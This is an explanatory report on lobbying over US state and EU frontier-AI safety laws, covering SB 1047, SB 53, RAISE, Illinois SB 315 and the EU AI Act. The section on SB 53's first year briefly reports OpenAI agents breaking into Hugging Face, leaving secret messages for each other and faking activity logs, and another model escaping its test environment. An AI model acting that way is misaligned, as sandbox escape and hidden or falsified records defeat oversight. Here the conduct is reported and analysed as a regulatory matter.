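Anthropic had requested six main changes. Legislators made three in full. They removed the new division and the pricing rule, and they made the quality of a safety plan a factor in judging reasonable care. They only partly narrowed early enforcement, and they kept the identity checks for cloud customers and most of the whistleblower protections that Anthropic considered too broad. Its smaller requests also had mixed results. For example, developers still had to report a safety incident within 72 hours, rather than the 15 days Anthropic wanted.

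In a letter to Newsom on August 21, Anthropic (2024) called the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill." This is good evidence that Anthropic influenced the amendments, because it had requested specific changes in writing three weeks before them, including the $10 million figure. But Anthropic was not the only influence. Calvin, writing for one of the bill's sponsors, said the changes also followed talks with academics and open-source developers. And in June, Wiener had already promised the privacy committee that he would keep working on enforcement.

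The amendments did little to reduce the opposition. Anthropic was now uncertain but thought that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs," while OpenAI came out against the bill on the same day. NetChoice and its coalition partners acknowledged in a letter urging a veto that the amendments were made in good faith, but objected that the bill still "regulates model development instead of misuse." Meeting that objection would have required a different bill. Anthropic partly blamed the bill's supporters, who it thought had been slow to see how much opposition unnecessary burdens would create.

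### Could developers have gone to jail?

Andreessen Horowitz ran a campaign website against SB 1047, and in June Y Combinator sent Wiener a letter signed by many start-ups. The letter warned that software developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate how people would misuse their products.

This claim had a basis in the bill's perjury clause but misdescribed the crime. Perjury in California carries up to four years in prison, but only for a statement that the person knows is false. The early bill could have sent an executive to prison for lying about a safety test, but not a developer who tested a model honestly and missed a danger. Wiener made this argument in a public reply on July 1. The opponents answered that they were not fearmongers and that his legal claims contradicted the bill's plain wording.

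The August amendments removed the clause, and Calvin wrote that the bill created no new criminal liability. Under the final text, published by the California Legislature, the attorney general could bring only civil cases. A company officer who knowingly filed a false statement might still have broken existing laws on false filings, but those laws applied whether or not Newsom signed SB 1047. The jail claim was therefore misleading in June and wrong about the final bill.

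### Other claims about the bill

On September 6, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) sent Newsom a letter asking for a veto, which said the bill imposed "untenable liability risks regardless of culpability." The final text mostly contradicts this, since it required developers to take reasonable care and required courts to consider how good a developer's safety plan was and whether the developer had followed it. But a separate clause prohibited releasing a model if there was "an unreasonable risk" of critical harm, and did not specify whether a developer that had been careful but missed the risk would be in violation. A court might have read that clause as a stricter standard, so the complaint had some basis.

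The letter also called the bill's checks on cloud customers "industry-killing." Cloud companies would have had to record a customer's identity, business purpose, payment details and internet addresses only if the customer used enough computing power to train a covered model, which would usually cost over $100 million. A first violation would have carried a fine of up to $50,000. Anthropic made the more modest and more plausible objection that the checks duplicated federal requirements.

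In June, the privacy committee's staff analyzed a version of the bill that would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The staff denied that the bill created a licensing regime, but this requirement was close to a license, even if a private company issued the certificate. The final bill replaced the certificate with a yearly audit that did not have to come before a release, so the staff's denial fits the final bill better than the version they analyzed.

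OpenAI's opposition letter hardly discussed what the bill required. Wiener said the company "doesn't criticise a single provision," according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). OpenAI did object to state officials enforcing rules on biological and nuclear risks, and warned that states would compete with the federal government for scarce experts, but it did not dispute any particular duty to test, plan or submit to audits. It wanted Congress to act instead. OpenAI said the three federal bills it had endorsed would back the US AI Safety Institute, give researchers access to AI resources and support AI education. None of these aims involved imposing SB 1047's requirements on developers. Anthropic also thought federal rules might be better in theory, but it doubted that Congress would pass any in time.

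### Democrats in Congress

On August 15, before the amended bill came out of committee, eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked Newsom to veto it if it passed. GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called this a rare move. Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) quotes their argument that it was unreasonable to expect developers to "completely control what end users do with their products." The members also thought developers might have to invade users' privacy to guarantee safe outcomes.

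Two of the eight, Zoe Lofgren and Anna Eshoo, reviewed the amendments and still opposed the bill. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on August 19, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) praised the new public reporting duties and supported the whistleblower protections, but saw too little evidence for such a restrictive law. They thought governments should prevent biological attacks mainly by controlling the physical tools needed to make weapons. They also feared that if only a few large companies had to comply, those companies would gain influence over the regulators. They wrote that they had both often defended California's laws against federal override, but that states should defer to Congress on this subject.

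Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed," as Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported. Politico suggested a personal motive, since Wiener might one day run for Pelosi's seat in Congress against her daughter. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections." Outsiders can't verify that, but eight of her colleagues had already taken the same position, so the suggested motive isn't needed to explain hers.

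OpenAI's letter cited the opposition of Lofgren, Pelosi and other members of Congress from California, which made the company's position look less self-interested. Industry may also have influenced these politicians. Lofgren and Eshoo wrote that their committee's staff regularly consulted industry as well as academics and government agencies.

### The supporters and the polls

SB 1047's three official sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode Justice (now Encode) and the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the National Organization for Women wrote to Newsom in favor, and more than 120 Hollywood figures signed a statement of support. The Los Angeles Times editorial board also backed the bill. Elon Musk endorsed it in late August, calling the decision a "tough call."

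Both sides also commissioned polls in 2024, with very different results.

| Who paid for the poll | Position on SB 1047 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute, July | In favor | 59% of Californians for the bill, 20% against |
| AI Policy Institute, late August | In favor | 70% for, 13% against |
| Center for AI Safety | Sponsor | 77% of Californians for requiring safety tests |
| Economic Security Project | Allied with a sponsor | 78% of voters nationwide for the bill |
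| CalChamber | Against | 28% for, 46% against |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. In its late August poll, the AI Policy Institute described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable if their models caused catastrophic harm and they had not taken appropriate precautions. This is a fair summary of the bill's purpose, but it mentions no costs, and few people would defend a company that had not taken appropriate precautions.

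CalChamber's question was more slanted. CalChamber told people that the bill would create a new state agency to decide how companies could develop AI, that start-ups might pay tens of millions of dollars in fines for disobeying state bureaucrats, and that some people expected companies to leave California. The August amendments removed the new division, and the bill's cost thresholds exempted nearly all start-ups.

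Support for the bill was 42 percentage points higher in the AI Policy Institute's late August poll than in CalChamber's. Since the wording made so much difference, most respondents had probably not formed an opinion of the bill itself. The polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of mandatory safety tests, but they don't suggest that many Californians would have held a veto against their governor.

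### Newsom's stated reasons

The governor's veto message gives three main reasons. The first is that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" while smaller models proved just as dangerous. Critics of compute thresholds had made the same argument. It applies fairly well to SB 1047, because a state agency could have lowered the compute threshold from 2027 but could not have changed the $100 million minimum cost. A dangerous model costing less than that would have stayed outside the law until legislators amended it. But the obvious remedy is to regulate more models, which the start-ups and investors who opposed SB 1047 did not want.

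Newsom's second objection was that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large model, whether or not the model was used in a high-risk setting or to make critical decisions. This is close to NetChoice's complaint about regulating development instead of misuse, and both are more convincing for harms such as biased hiring than for biological weapons. The bill also put its safety duties on the developer, so a business that used a large model for basic tasks would not have had to test it.

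The third reason was a lack of evidence. Newsom wanted rules based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems, meaning a study of how their abilities were developing. This resembles Lofgren's position. In her August 7 letter, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, she supported rules to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety." Newsom's message uses the same phrase to describe the work of the US AI Safety Institute. The phrase is unusual enough to suggest that whoever drafted the message had read her letter, though both could have taken it from another source. After the veto, Lofgren praised the decision and repeated that rules should rest on "empirical data," according to the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024).

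Newsom rejected other arguments from the bill's opponents. Chamber of Progress had said in *SB 1047 passes amidst growing chorus of opposition* (2024) that legislators were acting on "science fiction fantasies." Newsom wrote that he disagreed with anyone who saw "no problem here to solve" and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. He also disagreed with OpenAI's main point, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted," especially if Congress did not act. He came closer to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which had called the bill premature and said it would duplicate federal work, when he cited the guidance that the federal institute was preparing.

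Newsom's veto message does not mention jail, liability, shutdown duties or open-source software, although opponents had campaigned hard on all of them. It may not be a complete account of his thinking. On September 17, 12 days before the veto, he had said at a conference held by the software company Salesforce that he was worried about the bill's "chilling effect" on the open-source community.

### Which explanation fits best?

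A year later, Newsom signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, it covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its duties do not depend on whether a model is used in a high-risk setting. If those features had decided the veto, he should have objected to them again. He may have changed his mind after reading a report by experts he appointed after the veto. But SB 53 also required much less of developers. It included no duty of reasonable care enforced through lawsuits and no mandatory audit, which suggests the burden on companies mattered more to him than the threshold did.

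Newsom could have sincerely thought, without any corrupt motive, that SB 1047 demanded too much too soon. He opens his veto message by saying that California is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and a governor has good reason to worry about jobs and tax revenue.

Lobbying may have encouraged that belief. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an "intense lobbying campaign" by the tech industry, and some of the opponents' lobbyists had ties to the governor. Those ties could have helped them reach him when others could not, though the bill's supporters had access to famous people and newspapers. Two of the reasons in the veto message match industry arguments, but critics with no stake in the industry's profits had made them too. The earlier estimates, based on Newsom's usual veto rate, suggest that when he vetoes a bill after heavy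 lobbying, the odds that the lobbying caused the veto are roughly even.

Newsom may have vetoed the bill to help him attract donations from Silicon Valley for a presidential run, which many people expected. But Hollywood also donates heavily to Democrats, and many of its best-known figures wanted him to sign. He still had presidential ambitions when he signed SB 53, a milder bill. Those ambitions could explain why he preferred a milder bill, but so could several other motives.

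The opposition of Democrats in Congress probably mattered, if only because it protected Newsom politically. Critics could otherwise have presented the veto as a favor to technology companies, but because Pelosi and eight other Democrats opposed the bill, he could present it as a reasonable disagreement within the party. The wording he shared with Lofgren is the only specific trace of anyone's influence in the veto message, and it concerns how he explained the decision, which he could have made before looking for reasons.

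These explanations overlap, since lobbyists may have persuaded members of Congress who then persuaded the governor. Most plausibly, Newsom had real doubts about how much SB 1047 demanded, and the campaign strengthened those doubts and made a veto easier to defend. Testing this account would require earlier drafts of the veto message and what people wrote to his office while he was deciding, but California's public records law exempts the governor's correspondence from disclosure.

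## What was kept and what was cut in the state laws that passed?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a group of experts to recommend how California should regulate frontier models. One of its three leaders, Fei-Fei Li, had warned that SB 1047 would require a "kill switch." The others were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at UC Berkeley. The group published its report in June 2025, and Wiener based a new bill, SB 53, on its recommendations. New York and Illinois later passed similar laws.

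### From the expert report to SB 53

The experts called their approach "trust but verify" and did not endorse any bill. They wanted developers to disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and to report serious incidents to the government. They also thought whistleblower laws should protect employees who report a danger even if the company has broken no law. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) quotes their view that there was "unclear but growing evidence" for some risks, including AI-enabled biological attacks and loss of control.

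Two of their recommendations caused trouble later. They emphasized independent evaluation of developers' safety practices, and they cautioned against using company size to decide whom to regulate. They wrote that small companies can build influential and risky models, and gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example.

SB 53 turned most of the report into legal duties. Large developers must publish a safety plan that covers ten subjects, including how they decide that a model is dangerous and how they manage models that only their own staff use. They must also publish a report on each new model by the day of release, and regularly send the state a confidential summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although the law excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. The full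 text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53*.

| Provision | SB 1047, final text (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harms; release no model that poses an unreasonable risk of them | None; the developer must follow its own plan |
| Liability | Attorney general could seek penalties and damages after harm or an imminent threat | None for harm itself; penalties for breaking the law's publishing, reporting and planning duties |
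| Audits | Every year | None; the plan must describe any use of outside assessors |
| Shutdown | Developer had to be able to shut down models it controlled | None |
| Transparency | Redacted safety plan; attorney general could read the full version | Redacted safety plan and a report on each new model; no state right to read the full version |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
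| Whistleblowers | Protected when they reported violations or serious dangers | Special protection only for employees who handle the risk of critical safety incidents |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

SB 1047 would have let a court judge whether a developer's precautions were good enough, while SB 53 lets it judge only whether the developer did what it had promised. Wiener advertised this difference and ended a message about the new bill with "No liability," according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

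People harmed by a model can still sue under ordinary injury law, and SB 53 may help them. The Transformer article *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that published safety plans could show judges and juries what counts as reasonable care in the industry. If most developers test for a danger and one does not, people harmed by its model will be able to cite the plans as evidence.

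### What changed during the bill's passage

Legislators weakened SB 53 considerably in the last weeks before it passed. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a staff analysis for a September 11 hearing, lists 13 kinds of changes made "to address opposition concerns." The table shows the most important ones, along with one change that made the bill stricter.

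| Subject | Before the late amendments | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | Not required |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue above which the main duties apply | $100 million | $500 million |
| Theft of a model's weights | Developer had to report it if it could create a safety risk | Developer must report it only if someone is killed or injured |
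| Contractors who report dangers | Protected | Not protected |
| Updating the definition of a covered developer | Attorney general could do it | State technology department can only recommend changes |
| Risk assessments of models in internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Deaths or serious injuries that count as a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

The committee's wording is good evidence that opposition changed the bill, but it doesn't show who asked for which change. Wiener's staff said they were "unable to answer" that question when asked for San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*. His communications director did say that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics all took part in the discussions. Anthropic gave technical help, and Wiener talked with TechNet. Testifying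 for the bill at a hearing transcribed by CalMatters, Adam Billen also said the last amendments came from negotiations with the governor's administration and others. Newsom had vetoed the previous bill, so his staff may have had more influence than any company.

In a joint letter after the amendments, CalChamber, TechNet and the CCIA thanked Wiener for reducing the detail that developers had to publish, which suggests that this change met one of their requests. They still considered a $1 million fine excessive for "a possible paperwork error" and wanted developers to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before the state could impose a penalty. They also wanted the bill to say that a developer has no duties for models that unaffiliated companies have substantially modified. The final law includes none of these changes.

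The higher revenue threshold went against the same letter's request that the bill focus on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. The three groups had quoted the expert report's warning about small developers. The request was odd coming from CalChamber, which had opposed SB 1047 partly because of the burden on small businesses. Anthropic, by contrast, praised the exemption for smaller companies.

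In its letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California to count federal agreements and the EU code as compliance. It got only a little of this. The final law lets the state accept compliance with a federal standard, but only for incident reports and only if the standard is at least as strict as California's. The law does not count signing the EU code as compliance.

SB 53 drew much less opposition than SB 1047. The committee's analysis lists nine organizations, all business groups, that opposed SB 53 outright or unless amended, while San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organizations against SB 1047. Anthropic was the only large developer to support SB 53 publicly before it passed. It argued that without a law, competition could push developers to cut back their safety programs. Google took no public position, and OpenAI supported the bill only after Newsom signed it.

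The Assembly passed the bill 57–7 on September 12, and the California State Senate's *Senate Daily Summary* (2025) records a final vote of 29–8 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29, exactly a year after his veto. The California Governor's Office announcement, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025), said the law would install "commonsense guardrails."

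Under SB 53, the state can collect a $1 million fine only if the developer broke a duty, such as following its plan, and victims' families can sue separately. The fine is therefore not a price for deaths, though San Francisco Public Press calculated that it would come to $20,000 per life if an event killed 50 people. A better objection is that the fine is too small to deter anyone, since a company with $20 billion in annual revenue earns $1 million in about 26 minutes.

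### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025, while SB 53 was still changing. Governor Kathy Hochul could block it by not signing it before the end of the year, which gave her a strong position in negotiations. The technology industry lobbied against the bill during those months, and an industry-backed super PAC announced that it would campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the Assembly. Hochul proposed replacing almost all of the bill's text with language modeled on SB 53. Legislators resisted, and the two sides agreed to start from California's text and keep some of New York's provisions. Hochul signed the original bill on December 19 on the condition that the legislature amend it in the new year.

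| Provision | Text passed in June 2025 | Law as agreed in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers covered | Those that had spent over $100 million on computing for their models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Dangerous models | No release if there is an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
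| Incidents to report within 72 hours | Events showing an increased risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt | Mostly events that kill or injure someone |
| Oversight | Existing state agencies | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, paid for by large developers |

The new scope helps well-funded newcomers. The June text would have covered a start-up that had spent $150 million on computing but earned only $80 million a year, while the agreed law does not.

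These changes are hard to trace to particular requests, because the trade groups that wrote to Hochul mostly asked her to veto the bill, not amend it. The AI Alliance had complained about liability for other people's uses of a model, and removing the ban on dangerous releases partly met that complaint. But the new revenue threshold and the maximum fine for a first violation are the same as in SB 53. Much of New York's final law therefore came from the compromise California reached in September, so companies that helped weaken SB 53 may have weakened the RAISE Act too. Hochul also had her own reason to copy California, since matching rules are easier for companies to follow and for states to enforce.

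Legislators secured a shorter reporting deadline and more detailed safety plans than California requires, as well as a new office whose main job is to oversee the law. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the final law.

### Illinois and the return of audits

Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, follows the California and New York laws closely but adds a requirement that large developers hire an independent auditor every year. It was the first state law to require this, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The maximum fines are the same as New York's. The law also strengthens internal channels for whistleblowers and prevents cities from passing their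 own AI rules (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

Negotiators removed a similar audit requirement from New York's bill after months of heavy industry influence, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). Illinois's bill also faced strong opposition from technology companies, but OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, the Daily Herald reported. Legislators amended it to address concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a safety group. The amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor and what an audit should include, and they protected companies' confidential information, according to the Daily Herald. Changes like these make an audit workable, though an auditor can still check only whether a developer has kept its own promises.

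Illinois left its liability rules mostly unchanged. The new law was not based on the liability bills that OpenAI and Anthropic had separately backed, and an amendment to SB 315 specified that the bill gave private citizens no new right to sue.

California returned to auditing in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. Under SB 813, a state agency will designate private organizations qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets rules on their independence. This system resembles the licensed private regulators that Clark and Hadfield proposed in 2020. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813*, the group Fathom sponsored the bill, safety advocates supported it, and technology trade groups opposed it.

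The two laws set standards for auditors, which matter most where another rule requires developers to hire one. California has until January 1, 2028 to write its criteria for designating organizations, and the audit requirement in Illinois begins the same day. The first audits in Illinois may therefore come before California has designated many organizations.

### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the first public accusation of a violation came a month later. It concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated a "high" cybersecurity risk under its own safety plan. The plan called for special safeguards to stop such models from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

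OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and that it believed this one could not. It conceded that the plan's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had no definitive test for that ability. Calvin did not find the wording ambiguous. The attorney general's office declined to say whether it was investigating.

This dispute shows a weakness in a law that lets companies write their own rules. OpenAI wrote the plan, interpreted it, chose the tests and judged the results. An auditor could at least have given a second opinion before the release. A developer can also change its plan if it publishes the new version and its reasons. The Future of Life Institute found in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according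 to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

At a legislative hearing on August 10, an official from the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the July break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Three of the law's four types of reportable incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale.

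The official's conclusion is disputable because the fourth type covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Later in August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, reported that the OpenAI agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their activity logs. SB 53 excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it, but OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. The state could still argue that the deception didn't show the "materially increased catastrophic risk" that the law also requires.

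Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right, because the bill's final text covered incidents that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request. New York's June 2025 text had similar wording. Restoring the parts of SB 53 that legislators cut would have helped less, because the reporting rule they narrowed dealt with the theft of a developer's own model.

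Mandatory audits might also have produced more information. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate, but only for the period from June 26 to July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked. They had to accept these limits because OpenAI was free to refuse any investigation. However, a yearly audit would not necessarily have prevented the break-in.

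The public can't tell whether any company has reported a different incident, because SB 53 exempts these reports from public records requests. The state's first anonymized summary is due in 2027. Even Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." The large developers publish safety plans and reports on new models, but most already did before the law required it.

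Enforcement has depended on the attorney general, Rob Bonta. His department had estimated it would need eight staff and about $2 million a year to enforce the law. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported in February that he was building an AI accountability program and investigating xAI over sexual images. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

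In mid-November Bonta sued OpenAI. In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office said the company had misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Bonta also calls OpenAI a "public nuisance" in the suit, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026). The claim that OpenAI misled the public overlaps with SB 53's ban on false statements, but public nuisance is a much older legal doctrine. It also allows a court to order a defendant to end the nuisance, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. No fine under SB 53 has become public.

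### OpenAI's request for a stronger law

On August 21, 2026, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could bypass another organization's security and expose its confidential information. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* called OpenAI the first major AI company to request changes to the law.

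OpenAI's definition fits the Hugging Face break-in but leaves out other dangerous behavior. In July the company had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing website. That model probably wouldn't have met the definition, because it apparently hadn't breached anyone else's security. A model that deceived only its own developer wouldn't have met it either.

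The head of an AI control company said the proposal could create a "moat" around OpenAI by raising smaller developers' costs, though he thought the protections might also be necessary (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Most start-ups would be exempt if the rule kept SB 53's revenue threshold. A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom that early-stage companies often can't absorb compliance costs.

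OpenAI made the request in the last days of California's legislative session. That session formally ended on November 30 and the next begins on December 7, so no California bill was pending in early December. The state's technology department must recommend by January 1 whether to update SB 53's definitions, which gives legislators an early occasion to reconsider the law.

### A weaker SB 1047 or a better law?

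Critics can call SB 53 a diluted SB 1047 because it has the same author and many of the same ideas but lacks most of the provisions that could have forced a developer to act safely. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the bill's standard "low." After the Hugging Face break-in, a former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state policy by roughly two years.

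Defenders of SB 53 can answer that SB 1047 asked courts to enforce standards that nobody had yet worked out, and that its shutdown and liability rules confused even careful readers. SB 53 produces information first, which is what Casper and colleagues recommend when evidence is limited. It also became law, and two other states copied it. Wiener told KQED in July 2026 that he still thought SB 53 was strong, though he later said SB 1047's critics had been wrong. He was running for Congress at the time and had reason to defend his law and to claim that events had proved him right.

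The version of SB 53 that reached the Assembly's Appropriations Committee in July 2025 was mostly a redesign of SB 1047. It followed the experts' report and kept the report's emphasis on independent checks. In August and September, legislators mostly diluted the bill by removing the audits that the experts' advice supported and raising a size threshold that the experts had cautioned against. New York's law was similarly diluted between June and December.

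The Illinois law is the best evidence that California gave up more than it had to. To satisfy opponents, California legislators dropped an audit requirement that would have begun in 2030. Less than a year later, OpenAI and Anthropic supported one in Illinois that begins in 2028.

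## How did lobbying change the EU's rules for general-purpose models?

The European Union adopted binding duties for developers of the most capable models in 2024, more than a year before California did. The first draft of its AI Act contained no such duties. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed the Act in April 2021 and sorted AI by use. Its proposal would have banned a few uses, set strict rules for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants, and left most others alone. A model that people could use for almost anything did not clearly fit any of these categories.

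The elected European Parliament and the Council, where national governments vote, had to decide where general-purpose models belonged in the rules. Each body settles its own position, and then the two negotiate with each other and the Commission, mostly in private.

### OpenAI and the "high-risk" label

One option was to classify all general-purpose systems as high-risk, since someone might use them in hiring or policing. Their developers would then have had to meet the Act's strictest requirements on transparency, traceability and human oversight. Google and Microsoft wanted those requirements to fall on the companies that used a model for a high-risk purpose.

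OpenAI took the same side in a seven-page paper sent to EU officials in September 2022. Perrigo (2023) published the paper in TIME with *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, after obtaining Commission documents through freedom of information requests. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," OpenAI wrote of the model that preceded ChatGPT, though it accepted that people could use it in high-risk ways. OpenAI asked officials to drop an amendment on AI text and images that people might mistake for human work, and to rely on labeling instead. It also wanted to be able to update models quickly for safety reasons without a long official assessment, and to have exemptions for minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description.

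The law the EU adopted in 2024 included most of what OpenAI had asked for. It does not treat general-purpose models as high-risk by default, it requires labels on AI-generated content, and it exempts systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks in sensitive areas. Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now told TIME that an exemption added after OpenAI's paper "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI."

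But the paper may not have been the cause. Larger companies and some conservative members of the Parliament also made the same main request. The high-risk label came back in March 2023, six months after the paper, when the two members leading the Parliament's work proposed it for systems like ChatGPT. Members reported 67 meetings with lobbyists on AI that month, more than in any other month that year. By June the Parliament had dropped the idea. There was also a good argument against the label. The high-risk rules require a company to test a system for its intended purpose, and GPT-3 had no single purpose.

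OpenAI told TIME that it had written the paper at the request of EU policymakers, that the Act had since "evolved substantially," and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. A Commission source said that at an earlier meeting, in June 2022, "OpenAI did not tell us what good regulation should look like."

### The campaign of 2023

In June 2023, the Parliament proposed replacing the high-risk label with a separate category for "foundation models," which other companies adapt for many uses. Developers would have had to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy, and involve independent experts in testing.

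European companies then joined the opposition. About 150 of them signed an open letter that warned of "disproportionate compliance costs and disproportionate liability risks" for developers of foundation models. One of its three initiators was Cédric O, a former French minister who was now advising the start-up Mistral. In 2022, while still in government, O had said "we need more regulation." Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying in Brussels, wrote that French senators had criticized his conflict of interest and that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million.

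Mistral had about 20 employees, but the French government hoped it would build a European rival to ChatGPT. Its founders met the head of the Commission's technology department when the company was little more than two months old. In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023, and its founder attended a retreat with the whole cabinet. Aleph Alpha wanted the EU to regulate only the applications of AI models, and the German government adopted the same position.

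In November, France, Germany and Italy set out their alternative in a joint paper. Developers would follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing their models' capabilities and testing. The EU would impose no sanctions at first but could introduce them later if developers broke the codes. The three governments argued that the risks lay in how people applied AI, not in the technology itself. The Parliament's negotiators had recently walked out of a meeting over the same disagreement.

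Under the Council's voting rules, four of the EU's 27 governments can block a law if they represent more than 35 percent of the EU's population. France, Germany and Italy have about 47 percent between them, so they needed only one ally to block the law. A start-up that persuaded the French and German governments therefore had more influence on the outcome than its size suggests.

### The compromise

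Negotiators reached a deal in December 2023, after 36 hours of talks. It requires every developer of a general-purpose model to document the model, give information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Open models are partly exempt from these duties, as described earlier. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect their models against theft, and test them, including by trying to provoke dangerous behavior.

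Unlike California's threshold, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations creates only a presumption of systemic risk. The developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk.

The table compares the outcome with what companies and governments had asked for in 2023. Most of the company requests come from documents that Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* made public.

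| Request | Who made it | Adopted law |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate applications, not models | Microsoft, Aleph Alpha | Rejected; developers have their own duties |
| Codes of conduct without initial sanctions | France, Germany, Italy | Duties are binding, but the Commission could not fine developers in the first year |
| No special tier for advanced models | Google | Rejected |
| Duties only for the most capable models | Microsoft | Mostly granted; other developers have lighter duties |
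| No required role for independent experts | Microsoft | Granted; developers may do their own tests |
| No disclosure of copyrighted training material | Google, Microsoft | Partly rejected; developers must publish a summary of their training data |
| Report energy use instead of wider environmental impact | Microsoft | Granted |

Companies lost the main dispute, over whether developers should have binding duties, but won on several important details. How large those wins look depends on which earlier text the law is compared with. The adopted law is milder for most developers than the Parliament's 2023 position, but it imposes duties that were not in the Commission's 2021 proposal.

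Some matches in the table are stronger evidence of influence than others. Microsoft's request to focus on the most capable models is weak evidence. It appeared in a paper dated October 13, 2023, four days before the public learned that negotiators were considering separate tiers. Corporate Europe Observatory took this as a sign that Microsoft had inside information. If so, Microsoft may have been endorsing a plan that already existed. On independent experts, Microsoft had asked in writing for a specific deletion, and the final law leaves their use optional. But in August 2023 the US government had separately suggested that the experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

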